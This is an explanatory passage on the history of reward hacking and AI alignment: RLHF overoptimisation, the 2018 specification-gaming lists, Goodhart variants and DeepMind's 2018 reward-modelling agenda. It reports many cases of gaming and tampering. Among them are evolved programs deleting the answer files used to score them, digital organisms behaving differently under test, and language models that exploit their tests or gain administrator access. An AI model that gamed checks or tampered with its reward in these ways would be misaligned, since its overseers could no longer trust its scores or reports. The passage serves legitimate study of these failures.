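Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. The loophole must therefore come at least partly from the limited information in the comparisons, and not only from a separate network that the agent can exploit.

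The number of comparisons had puzzled Gao and colleagues, who found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. The largest possible true gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, and a limit on the KL divergence, K, can restrict it further:

gain ≈ σ√(2 · min(K, log M)).

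Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and the formula leaves out a factor for how many of those answers suit a given prompt. Comparisons give no information about answers that were never compared. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M such draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. This limit holds however the reward model is trained.

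Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, then going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. They also conclude that the distance a model may safely move from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. As in 2022, a program supplied all the labels, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

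This rule assumes that the comparisons come from one fixed set. The remedy in 2017 and 2018 was to collect new comparisons as the model changed, but the effect of doing this with language models is less well understood. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found no earlier systematic study of overoptimisation when researchers repeat the whole process in rounds.

Other researchers try to identify where a reward model is unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the problem is worst when comparisons are scarce and grows as the language model moves away from the data used to train the reward model. For some answers, the reward model even misjudges whether they are better or worse than average, so training pushes the language model in the wrong direction. The paper proposes weighting each answer in training by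 how reliable that judgement is. With this method, the true reward kept improving in the paper's experiments.

No general solution exists yet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistical foundations, lists the question of when optimising a learned reward remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), large models that exploit a reward rarely fail completely at the task. They learn to look good to whoever or whatever evaluates them, much as the robot hand did. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check the finished system with new human judgements, prompts designed to make it fail, and separate safety tests, rather than rely on a high score from the reward model.

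## The lists of specification-gaming examples, 2018

By 2018 the robot hand that fooled its judges was one of many stories of specification gaming. Researchers had swapped these stories for decades, mostly in conversation, and rarely published them. That spring, a public spreadsheet combined several people's collections. AI safety researchers could then cite dozens of cases alongside the boat race and the older thought experiments.

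### Collecting the stories

One of the collections grew out of a story that was probably false. In a common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it worked perfectly until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gathers versions going back to 1992, which differ on whether the network was finding hidden tanks or telling American tanks from Russian ones, and on whether it relied on the weather, the shadows or the way the film was developed.

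Branwen traces the legend to the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether an early network was detecting shapes or only brightness. Nobody could answer on the spot, and as people retold the exchange, they came to describe the possible flaw as a real one. Branwen argues that people should use real examples instead of repeating the story, and began a list of them that included the bicycle agent of 1998.

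Catherine Olsson, another researcher, kept a second list. Alex Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning at Google, added more cases in a February 2018 essay about why deep reinforcement learning was hard to use. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to reach a point above a table. The programmer had defined the point relative to the table but had not anchored the table, so the arm slammed the table until it fell over and the point landed next to the arm. Irpan acknowledged that several of these stories were second-hand.

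The largest collection came from research on *evolutionary algorithms*, which make randomly altered copies of candidate solutions, score them with a *fitness function*, and make the next generation mostly from the highest scorers. The fitness function plays the same role as the reward function in reinforcement learning. Lehman, Clune and colleagues compiled *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by asking the field's mailing lists for surprising results. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The people who witnessed the events became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Few of these stories had appeared in print before, because researchers usually fix the fault, run the experiment again and report only the version that worked.

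Victoria Krakovna, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the gridworlds, merged the existing lists in April 2018. She used the name *specification gaming* for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended, whatever kind of algorithm produced it. She included only clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. The list had 30 examples at launch and a form for submitting more. In a later review, she reported 20 additions and estimated that the whole project had taken her about ten hours. In April 2020, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) put the total at around 60.

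The list spread quickly, partly because it was fun to read, according to Krakovna. By November 2018 it had reached general readers through *How AI Agents Cheat*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog. Researchers also began citing the list as evidence. Manheim (2019) used it in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* to show how a single system can fail, then discussed failures that involve several systems.

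### How the objectives failed

The four cases in the table come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Each went wrong for a different reason.

| Intended goal | What earned a high score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that move over land with limbs or snake-like motions | Average speed over the ground during ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures fell over, and some added a somersault |
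| A repaired version of a faulty sorting program | Passing tests that checked whether the output was in order | The repaired program always returned an empty list, which is never out of order |
| Software that brakes a landing aircraft quickly but gently | Low mechanical stress in a physics simulation | The software applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero |
| Neural networks that learn during their lifetime which foods are poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | The networks ignored the food and alternated between eating and refusing |

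The falling creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 exploited a badly chosen measure. When a rigid creature 10 metres tall topples over, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, so it averages about half a metre per second over ten seconds without walking. Sims removed the advantage by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

The sorting tests had a gap that no human programmer would have thought of using. The aircraft simulator had an overflow bug, in which a number too large to store rolls over to zero, as a five-digit odometer does after 99,999. In the food experiment, the scoring was sound, but food and poison accidentally always alternated in the data, so a network could get everything right by reversing its last result. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the order.

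Peter Krcah's jumping creatures show what can happen when a designer repairs a measure. Krcah wanted creatures that jump as high as possible, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but it also produced motionless towers. The centre of gravity of a half-metre tower is at about 25 centimetres, higher than the small creatures could jump.

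Krcah then scored each creature by how high the block that started closest to the ground rose, so that towers could not score by standing still. Some very tall creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the block at the foot up into the air.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 Lego experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. To help it learn to lift the red brick, they added a shaping reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the brick over instead. Flipping a brick 3 centimetres tall puts its bottom face 3 centimetres above the table, which earns as much reward as lifting the brick that far and is much easier. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would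 also require the top face to be above the bottom one and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

In Charles Ofria's experiment, as with the robot hand, the behaviour defeated an evaluation. Ofria studied how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with harmful mutations. To isolate that effect, he tried to stop them from getting better at replicating. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

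Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly elsewhere. He made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but the rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half of the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage replicated in the normal environment instead of using a separate test.

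These organisms were not aware that anyone was testing them. Random mutation produced many variants, and the test deleted every fast replicator except those that appeared slow during the test. A test that removes bad behaviour also selects for bad behaviour that it can't detect. This lesson is more general than those from most of the other cases.

The eighth case comes from the video game Qbert, in which the player hops between platforms to complete each level. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s could learn to play Atari games well, using the game's score as the objective. One evolved player completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous record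 of around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why this happened. The same player scored low in 22 of 30 test games.

### Gaming and tampering

Krakovna found the list useful for separating two problems that the term "reward hacking" had covered since 2016. In her account, *reward gaming* exploits an incorrectly designed reward function, while *reward tampering* exploits one that is incorrectly implemented or that the agent can reach because it is part of the environment. The boat race is gaming, because the game awarded points exactly as its makers intended. Krakovna classed the blinking platforms in Qbert as tampering, because the game's makers never meant it to award those points.

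The two cases also needed different fixes. OpenAI needed a better measure of racing, while the makers of Qbert already had a reasonable measure and needed to fix their program.

Another Qbert trick shows how much the classification can depend on a detail. The player repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platform and earned points for killing the enemy. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player lost a life each time but scored enough points to win it back. That would be gaming, since every rule worked as designed. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz, a bug kept the game from counting the lost life, which would make the trick tampering in Krakovna's sense.

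Setting off a bug may not count as tampering, if tampering means interfering with the process that computes the reward. The Qbert player didn't alter the scoring program. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues treated simulator bugs as a separate class, caused by the designer's false assumptions about the environment. They kept "tampering" for agents that affect the objective itself, whether it is a reward function stored on a computer or a preference in someone's head. Their example was a traffic system that nudges users to prefer destinations that are easier to reach.

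The collection already included a clearer case of tampering. GenProg, the algorithm that produced the empty list, repairs programs by evolving them. In another experiment, researchers scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which they had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare and gave all of these candidates full marks.

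Krakovna wrote in her review that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel. She thought this was probably because agents at the time had so few actions available. The file deletion comes close, but it resulted from a random mutation and gave the program no lasting control over its score.

Krakovna's statement no longer holds. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes language models that exploit the tests used to score them, including one that considered making a checking function always return "true". Some models also gained administrator control of an internal system at the company training them. These are not quite the extreme case, in which a system sets its own reward directly. But a model that can make its test pass regardless of what it does already controls the part of the process that decides its score. Her explanation has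 held up better, since these models can write and run code, while an Atari-playing system can only move a joystick.

### Hacks and creative solutions

Some surprising solutions are exactly what a designer hopes for. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they had an algorithm search for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

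Lehman and colleagues count the gait found by Cully's team as a legitimate solution and Sims's falling creatures as a failure. Both satisfied the stated objective in a way nobody had foreseen, but Cully's team wanted as many ways of moving as possible, while Sims wanted creatures that moved under their own power.

Another example with a robot arm is harder to classify. Researchers disabled the arm's gripper to see how it would push a small box around a table without grasping it. The algorithm found that hitting the box in a certain way forced the gripper open and left the box firmly in its grip. This defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it would have pleased anyone who only wanted the box moved.

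Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum. The flipped Lego brick is at one end, and at the other is the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished experts before it proved pivotal. Krakovna's group says there is no objective way to tell the two types apart, and that the judgement depends on the purpose of the work. If researchers use a game only to test how well an algorithm maximises a score, finding a loophole is a sign that the algorithm works.

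This is a weakness in the definition, because a designer's intention is often clear only after the designer has seen the result and objected to it. It is also a reason to ask people to judge behaviour, as the 2017 experiments did, because they can object to a flipped brick even if they never thought to forbid it.

The food experiment also fits the definition awkwardly. Its scoring was correct, but the order of the examples was at fault. Krakovna and colleagues cover such cases by counting the choice of training environment as part of the specification. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) later gave the separate name *goal misgeneralisation* to cases where a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The food networks wouldn't qualify, because they would simply have failed once the order changed.

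### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law describes many of these cases but doesn't explain why a particular measure fails. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had proposed that at least four mechanisms cause such failures. In March 2018, the same month the evolution anecdotes appeared, Manheim and Garrabrant worked out these mechanisms in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, someone cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts any option whose M is above some threshold. Raising the threshold means optimising harder. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency (2019)*, and the others come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

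| Kind | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy also chooses the errors in it | A coach picks basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the relationship changes it | Someone builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind |
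| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* describes it as apparently the easiest to beat, and both can be right. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error, both G and the error are normally distributed, and the variance of G is three times that of the error. An option that scores 8 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 3/4 × 8 = 6 points above average on the goal. Anyone who knows the two variances can correct for the exaggeration, but still can't tell which of two options with equal scores is better.

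The extremal kind fits many of the listed cases. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two versions. In the first, a simple rule fitted to ordinary cases becomes inaccurate far from them. For example, speed over the ground is a good sign of walking among creatures that use their legs, but not among rigid towers. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some point. In the aircraft simulator, the recorded force followed the real one until the number grew too large to store, and then fell to zero.

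Ofria's organisms resemble the adversarial kind, although they had no aims. His test favored organisms that replicated slowly, while the normal environment favored those that replicated fast, and the most successful organisms did each where it was favored. The windmills show that a proxy can also fail without anyone exploiting it or misunderstanding anything beforehand.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, later proved that the severity of the problem depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. They distinguish a *weak* form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further stops helping the goal, from a *strong* form, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, which statisticians call a long tail.

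A bug like the one in Qbert can make extreme selection fail where mild selection works. Imagine 1,000 programs whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each program's score equals its quality, except that one worthless program triggers a bug and scores a million. Keeping the 500 highest scorers raises average quality from about 5 to about 7.5, even though the worthless program is among them. Keeping only the highest scorer selects the worthless program, whose quality is 0. Quantilisation is based on the same reasoning.

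*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law is about. The second objection is fair as a point of history, since Goodhart was describing what happens when a government acts on a statistic. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories don't match the original discussions. The four kinds are still useful to a designer because they call for different precautions. For example, more data near the extremes would help with a misleading wind gauge but wouldn't stop people from breeding cobras.

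### What a list can prove

Krakovna's main argument for the list was that it weakens a common response to single cases, which is that the designer could just close the loophole. That response is less convincing after 50 cases, because each loophole looks obvious only in hindsight. She concluded that closing loopholes one at a time doesn't scale.

The histories of a few cases support this better than the number of cases does. Fifty designers who each made one mistake might all have succeeded on the second attempt. But Krcah's second attempt failed, and so did Ofria's first repair. In another anecdote, physicists wanted an algorithm to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point because their model of the forces allowed it. After they corrected the model, the algorithm found a solution that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the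 collaboration.

But in many cases the researchers fixed the problem. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases, the researchers eventually closed the gaps and got better programs. Sims's creatures evolved many interesting ways of moving once he had repaired his simulator. The collection therefore shows that designers are bad at foreseeing loopholes, but not that they can't repair the ones they find, at least when a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

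A designer also has to notice that something is wrong. In the aircraft experiment, Robert Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. GenProg's perfect scores also appeared suddenly. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch what their solutions do instead of trusting the score. A loophole that raised a score by only 5% might go unnoticed and so never reach a list. The listed cases are the conspicuous ones, so they may make specification gaming look easier to detect than it is.

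The lists don't show how common specification gaming is, because they don't include the total number of experiments. The same 50 cases could have come from 1,000 experiments, a rate of 5%, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.05%. Contributors submitted the stories they found striking, and Lehman and colleagues kept about a third of what they received. Irpan thought that reward hacking was the exception and that agents more often got stuck on a poor solution.

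The lists also probably miss most cases, because researchers usually repair a faulty objective and publish only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues believe the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. They know the field well, but this is an impression. They also conclude that the number and variety of their anecdotes suggest surprise is common, but a call for surprising stories would bring in plenty of them even if surprise were rare.

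Most of the cases come from games and simulations, where mistakes do little harm. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the real world has no simulator bugs but argue that a bug is just one kind of false assumption about the environment. A company building a traffic-management system might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently capable system might find one. The analogy is reasonable, and the incidents that Rogero describes make it much stronger than in 2020. The cases from 2018 couldn't establish it because almost none of the systems could affect anything outside their own experiments.

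The cases are much better documented than the tank story, and most link to a paper that anyone can check. This makes errors easier to catch but doesn't prevent them, as the two accounts of the Qbert trick show. Branwen found another error in a popular story about a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had trained that network badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

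A few reliable cases are enough to show that something happens, and the lists showed that very different algorithms, given objectives written by competent people, produced results those people did not want. Lehman and colleagues suggested a survey to find out how often researchers meet such surprises. Researchers measured rates of cheating only later, when they built benchmarks to count it in language models.

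## DeepMind's reward-modelling agenda, November 2018

The specification-gaming cases showed that competent designers often overlook loopholes but usually recognise a bad result. In November 2018, a DeepMind group led by Jan Leike built a research agenda on this difference, proposing that people judge an agent's results instead of writing its reward function. A reward model would learn from those judgements and supply the agent's reward during training, as in the 2017 experiments on robots and Atari games. When results became too complex for a person to judge alone, agents trained the same way on simpler tasks would help the person judge them.

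### The agent alignment problem

Unlike Atari games, answering emails and running a business don't come with a score, and the goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. Leike and colleagues therefore posed the *agent alignment problem* as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?"

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" formalises the problem by removing the reward function from the standard model of reinforcement learning. The agent still receives observations and chooses actions, and its policy can depend on its whole *history* of observations and actions. It can also communicate with its user through demonstrations, ratings, comparisons or other means. A solution is a policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions. That policy can't be determined from the environment alone, because two users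 with identical kitchens may want the agent to cook different dinners.

The agenda builds on earlier ones, including the 2015 research priorities, Soares's report on value learning, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", MIRI's two agendas and DeepMind's own gridworlds. Leike and colleagues regarded scalable oversight as a narrower version of the alignment problem. They found MIRI's theoretical questions useful mainly as a source of intuitions, because even complete answers would leave a gap between the theory and working agents. They shared the Berkeley group's idea that an agent should pursue a reward it can't see directly, but objected that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning replaces the problem of writing a reward function with that of writing a prior over reward functions. It also assumes that people know their own reward function, though they are seldom aware of all their preferences.

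A solution had to keep working for agents more capable than people. It also had to be cheap, because developers would otherwise have a reason to build unaligned agents. It didn't have to be perfect. Leike and colleagues point out that physicists haven't unified gravity with the other forces but know enough to build GPS satellites.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In reward modelling, a reward model learns from the user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

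Suppose a robot is learning to cook. The user tastes the dinners and says which are better, and the learning algorithm works out which of the robot's thousands of movements made the difference. If the user had to reward each movement, they would need to know which movements lead to a good dinner, and the robot would be unlikely to cook much better than the user. A robot that imitates a cook has the same limit. Leike and colleagues thought imitation might still be useful for producing AI research assistants to help with other alignment work.

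Separating the two also makes failures easier to diagnose. If the robot keeps burning dinner, developers can show the reward model a burnt dinner. A high score means the reward model has learned the wrong goal, and a low score means the robot hasn't learned to cook. Developers can also swap in a better learning algorithm and keep the reward model, although the frozen Atari reward models suggest the new agent would need fresh feedback.

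### Two premises and a large conclusion

One premise of the argument is that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. In support, Leike and colleagues argue that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning, given enough labelled examples, has done well with concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

The Atari experiments had shown that an agent searches for whatever its reward model scores too highly, which the comparison with cats and dogs leaves out. So "accurately enough" must mean accurately enough to withstand that search. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do badly on deceptive and unfamiliar inputs, but say this doesn't contradict their premise.

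Leike and colleagues also assume that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it, just as most diners can judge a meal they couldn't cook. If this holds, people can train agents to do things they can't do themselves. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since anyone who can tell whether "yes" is right can answer the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

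"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" concludes that reward modelling could solve every specification problem at once. Its examples are agents that interfere with their off switch, cause side effects, cheat when nobody is supervising them, break out of containment, or create other agents to help them. Users would object to all of this behaviour, so a reward model that has learned their intentions would penalise it, and researchers wouldn't need a separate solution for each problem.

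Leike and colleagues support this ambition with a short existence proof. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all these problems. If H isn't empty, define a reward function that pays the agent every few steps if its history belongs to H, and pays nothing otherwise. An agent that maximises this reward stays within H, so a reward function that removes every specification problem exists. (Strictly, the proof also needs a policy that can stay within H whatever chance brings, which a non-empty H doesn't guarantee.)

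The proof is of little practical use because the reward function it describes already distinguishes good histories from bad ones, which is what the reward model has to learn. Similarly, a short program exists that prints next week's winning lottery numbers, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find it. As Leike and colleagues note, the proof doesn't show that the reward model can represent the right function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, or that the agent can then learn the right behaviour from it.

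### Recursive reward modelling

Some results are beyond a person's ability to judge. They may be highly technical, like machine code, or take years to appear, like the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. For such tasks Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*:

1. The user trains an agent, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided.
2. A₁ helps the user judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements and trains A₂.
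3. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and the process continues.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" uses an agent that writes fantasy novels as its main example. If a novel takes ten hours to read and the reward model needs 1,000 comparisons between two novels, the user would have to read for 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. An assistant could instead summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the prose. If the user needed only half an hour with the report on each novel, the 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000 hours. Each of the assistant's tasks is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistant with ordinary reward modelling.

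The reports have to cover everything that matters. If none of them covers plagiarism, the writing agent can earn a high reward by copying an existing book. Leike and colleagues suggest using agents here too, one to propose a list of things to check and another to look for omissions.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares recursive reward modelling to a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them, with help from other teams. Such a company can do work that no single person could do or even assess. As the chain of agents grows, the user does a smaller share of the judging and must trust the helper agents with more of it.

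Whether errors accumulate along the chain is an open question. If each round of judging is right 95% of the time when the help it relies on is right, and always wrong otherwise, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of judgements are right after ten rounds. Leike and colleagues hope that the process can correct itself, for instance by using several helpers. If three helpers err independently and the majority decides, the error rate per round falls from 5% to about 0.7%, and about 93% of judgements are still right after ten rounds. But helpers with similar training would probably share many errors, which a majority vote can't correct. If researchers could bound the accumulated error, they could argue step by step that every agent in the chain is aligned, as in a proof by induction.

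### The analogy with alternating quantifiers

Leike and colleagues also defend the scheme with an analogy from complexity theory, which they took from the 2018 proposal for AI debate. Suppose the task is to find a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once, using only existing roads. There are up to 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible routes, but anyone can check a proposed route by looking up 20 roads. Logicians would write the task as

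∃x. φ(x),

which means "there is an x for which φ(x) is true". The agent proposes the route x, and the user's check is φ. Most computer scientists believe that some problems of this kind are far harder to solve than to check, and Leike and colleagues count this in favour of their premise about judging.

With a helper, the user can deal with formulas like

∃x ∀y. φ(x, y),

or "there is an x such that φ(x, y) is true for every y". Here x might be a plan and y an objection to it. A₂ proposes a plan, A₁ looks for its most serious weakness, and the user decides whether the plan survives. The user doesn't have to think of every objection, because a plan that survives the strongest one survives them all. Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier. Mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, so Leike and colleagues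 suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

The analogy is loose in two ways. "For every y" covers all possible objections, while a real helper finds only some of them. If an agent claims that the 20 towns have no round trip, the helper's failure to find one is good evidence only if the helper would have found one that existed. (The example also limits the reply about yes-or-no questions, because a route is a short explanation of a "yes", but nobody knows of a short explanation that always works for a "no".) The analogy also assumes that the user's final check is correct. That is reasonable for roads on a map, but no similar check exists for a novel.

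### Amplification and debate

Two other proposals from 2018 aimed to help people supervise work they can't judge alone. In Christiano's *iterated amplification*, a person works with copies of an AI system to do something that neither could do alone. A new system learns to produce the same results quickly and replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

One version imitates the way an expert reasons. Leike and colleagues illustrate it with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. The system splits this into how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long shops and households store them. With six million people, two pineapples each and one week of storage, the estimate is about 230,000. The steps are visible, which may make such a system easier to trust. Recursive reward modelling doesn't require the agent to reason like an expert, because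 the user judges only the outcome. Leike and colleagues thought this might make recursive reward modelling more competitive, at least where outcomes are easy to judge.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two copies of an agent take turns making short statements about a question. A person then chooses the one that said the most true and useful things. The central assumption is that telling the truth is easier than lying. In early experiments, debating agents improved the accuracy of an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Leike and colleagues asked whether the assumption holds when facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

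In an online discussion of the agenda, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, pointed out that Christiano had already suggested applying reward modelling recursively. Dai was glad that Christiano's ideas would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't produce an independent approach. Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure" how recursive reward modelling related to Christiano's amplification. His group had taken amplification to mean imitating expert reasoning, and he now found the term so broad that he couldn't tell what it excluded. Christiano answered that recursive reward modelling did fit his framework, although he understood that the DeepMind group had arrived at it mostly independently. Unlike Leike, he didn't count debate as a form of amplification, but he expected that debate and amplification would either both work or both fail.

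The agenda's main novelty was therefore its detailed list of possible problems and remedies, not the recursion. Researchers could start testing these remedies on existing agents.

### Five challenges

| Challenge | Question | Approaches that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Can people afford to give enough? | Online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
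| Feedback distribution | Is the reward model right about situations the agent hasn't visited? | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | Can the agent find loopholes in the reward? | Online feedback, off-policy feedback, model-based planning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Can the agent avoid disasters without causing one first? | Off-policy feedback, model-based planning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
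| Reward-result gap | Does a correct reward lead to correct behaviour? | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

To reduce the *amount of feedback* needed, developers could use films and books, which contain much information about what people want. Leike and colleagues estimated that the feature-length films in a large online database last about 500,000 hours in total. If annotating an hour of film takes ten hours at $10 an hour, annotating them all would cost about $50 million. Hierarchical feedback lets the user comment separately on a novel's spelling and plot, and feedback in ordinary language conveys more than a choice between two clips. Leike and colleagues also suggested that capable agents might need less feedback if they had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation from other tasks.

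*Feedback distribution* is a problem because the reward model has to steer the agent toward good situations it has never visited and away from bad ones. Uncertainty estimates would let the agent ask the user, or act cautiously, when a situation looks unfamiliar. The reward model's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalise in one way rather than another, also matters. Neural networks commonly used in 2018 extended trends in a straight line. If a reward model is trained only on cakes baked between 150 and 180 degrees, and the ones baked at higher temperatures are better, it may give its highest reward to a cake baked at 1,000 degrees.

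Leike and colleagues divide *reward hacking* into gaming and tampering, and suggest that gaming may be the greatest weakness of reward modelling. Their main remedy is *online feedback*, in which the user keeps judging the agent's behaviour while it learns, as in the Atari experiments, where this had worked. They also propose *adversarial training*, in which other agents search for inputs that fool the reward model and the user labels what they find. They recommend guarding against tampering with agents that use a model of the world to plan ahead and score each plan with their current reward model, much like the model lookahead in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

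An *unacceptable outcome* is one the agent must avoid even once, such as a cooking robot serving a meal with a poisonous ingredient. Feedback on meals the robot has already served comes too late. *Off-policy feedback* concerns things the agent hasn't done, such as a user's story about someone who cooked with the wrong mushrooms. *Side-constraints* block an action outright. A penalty may not be enough, because an agent that loses 100 points for a dangerous action will still take it if it expects the action to gain it 1,000 points later.

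The *reward-result gap* is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent's behaviour seems to maximise. Even a correct reward may be too sparse to learn from, or the agent may explore too little to find good behaviour. Developers may then need to adapt the reward to the agent's weaknesses, which already followed from the optimal reward problem.

Several of these remedies require more human attention, so they compete for it. Leike and colleagues concede that adversarial training might fix reward hacking but still need more labels than is practical to collect. Side-constraints require the user to know which actions could end in disaster, and the user may need help from other agents to identify them.

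Even if reward modelling worked, developers would need evidence that it had. Leike and colleagues recommend tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, methods for examining what happens inside neural networks, and formal verification. They also suggest splitting an agent in two, so that one part writes a plan for the user to approve and the other carries it out. Verification raises the problem of validity that Russell and colleagues described in 2015. If a model has learned the specification from people, a proof that the agent satisfies it is useful only to the extent that the model learned it correctly.

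### Whose preferences

Leike and colleagues write that they aren't offering a plan that would achieve alignment if someone carried it out. They also exclude the *preference payload*, their term for the questions of whose preferences an agent should serve, how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, and when an agent should disobey. They consider these questions obviously important but restrict the agenda to one agent with one user. They claim the method is neutral between ethical and political views as long as people supply enough feedback.

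That claim is harder to defend once several people train one reward model. If 60 of 100 people prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones, a reward model trained on all their comparisons will score short answers higher. An agent that maximises this reward will always write short answers, even for the 40 who prefer long ones. The method works equally well for any group of judges, but whoever chooses the group and pools its comparisons has decided whose preferences count.

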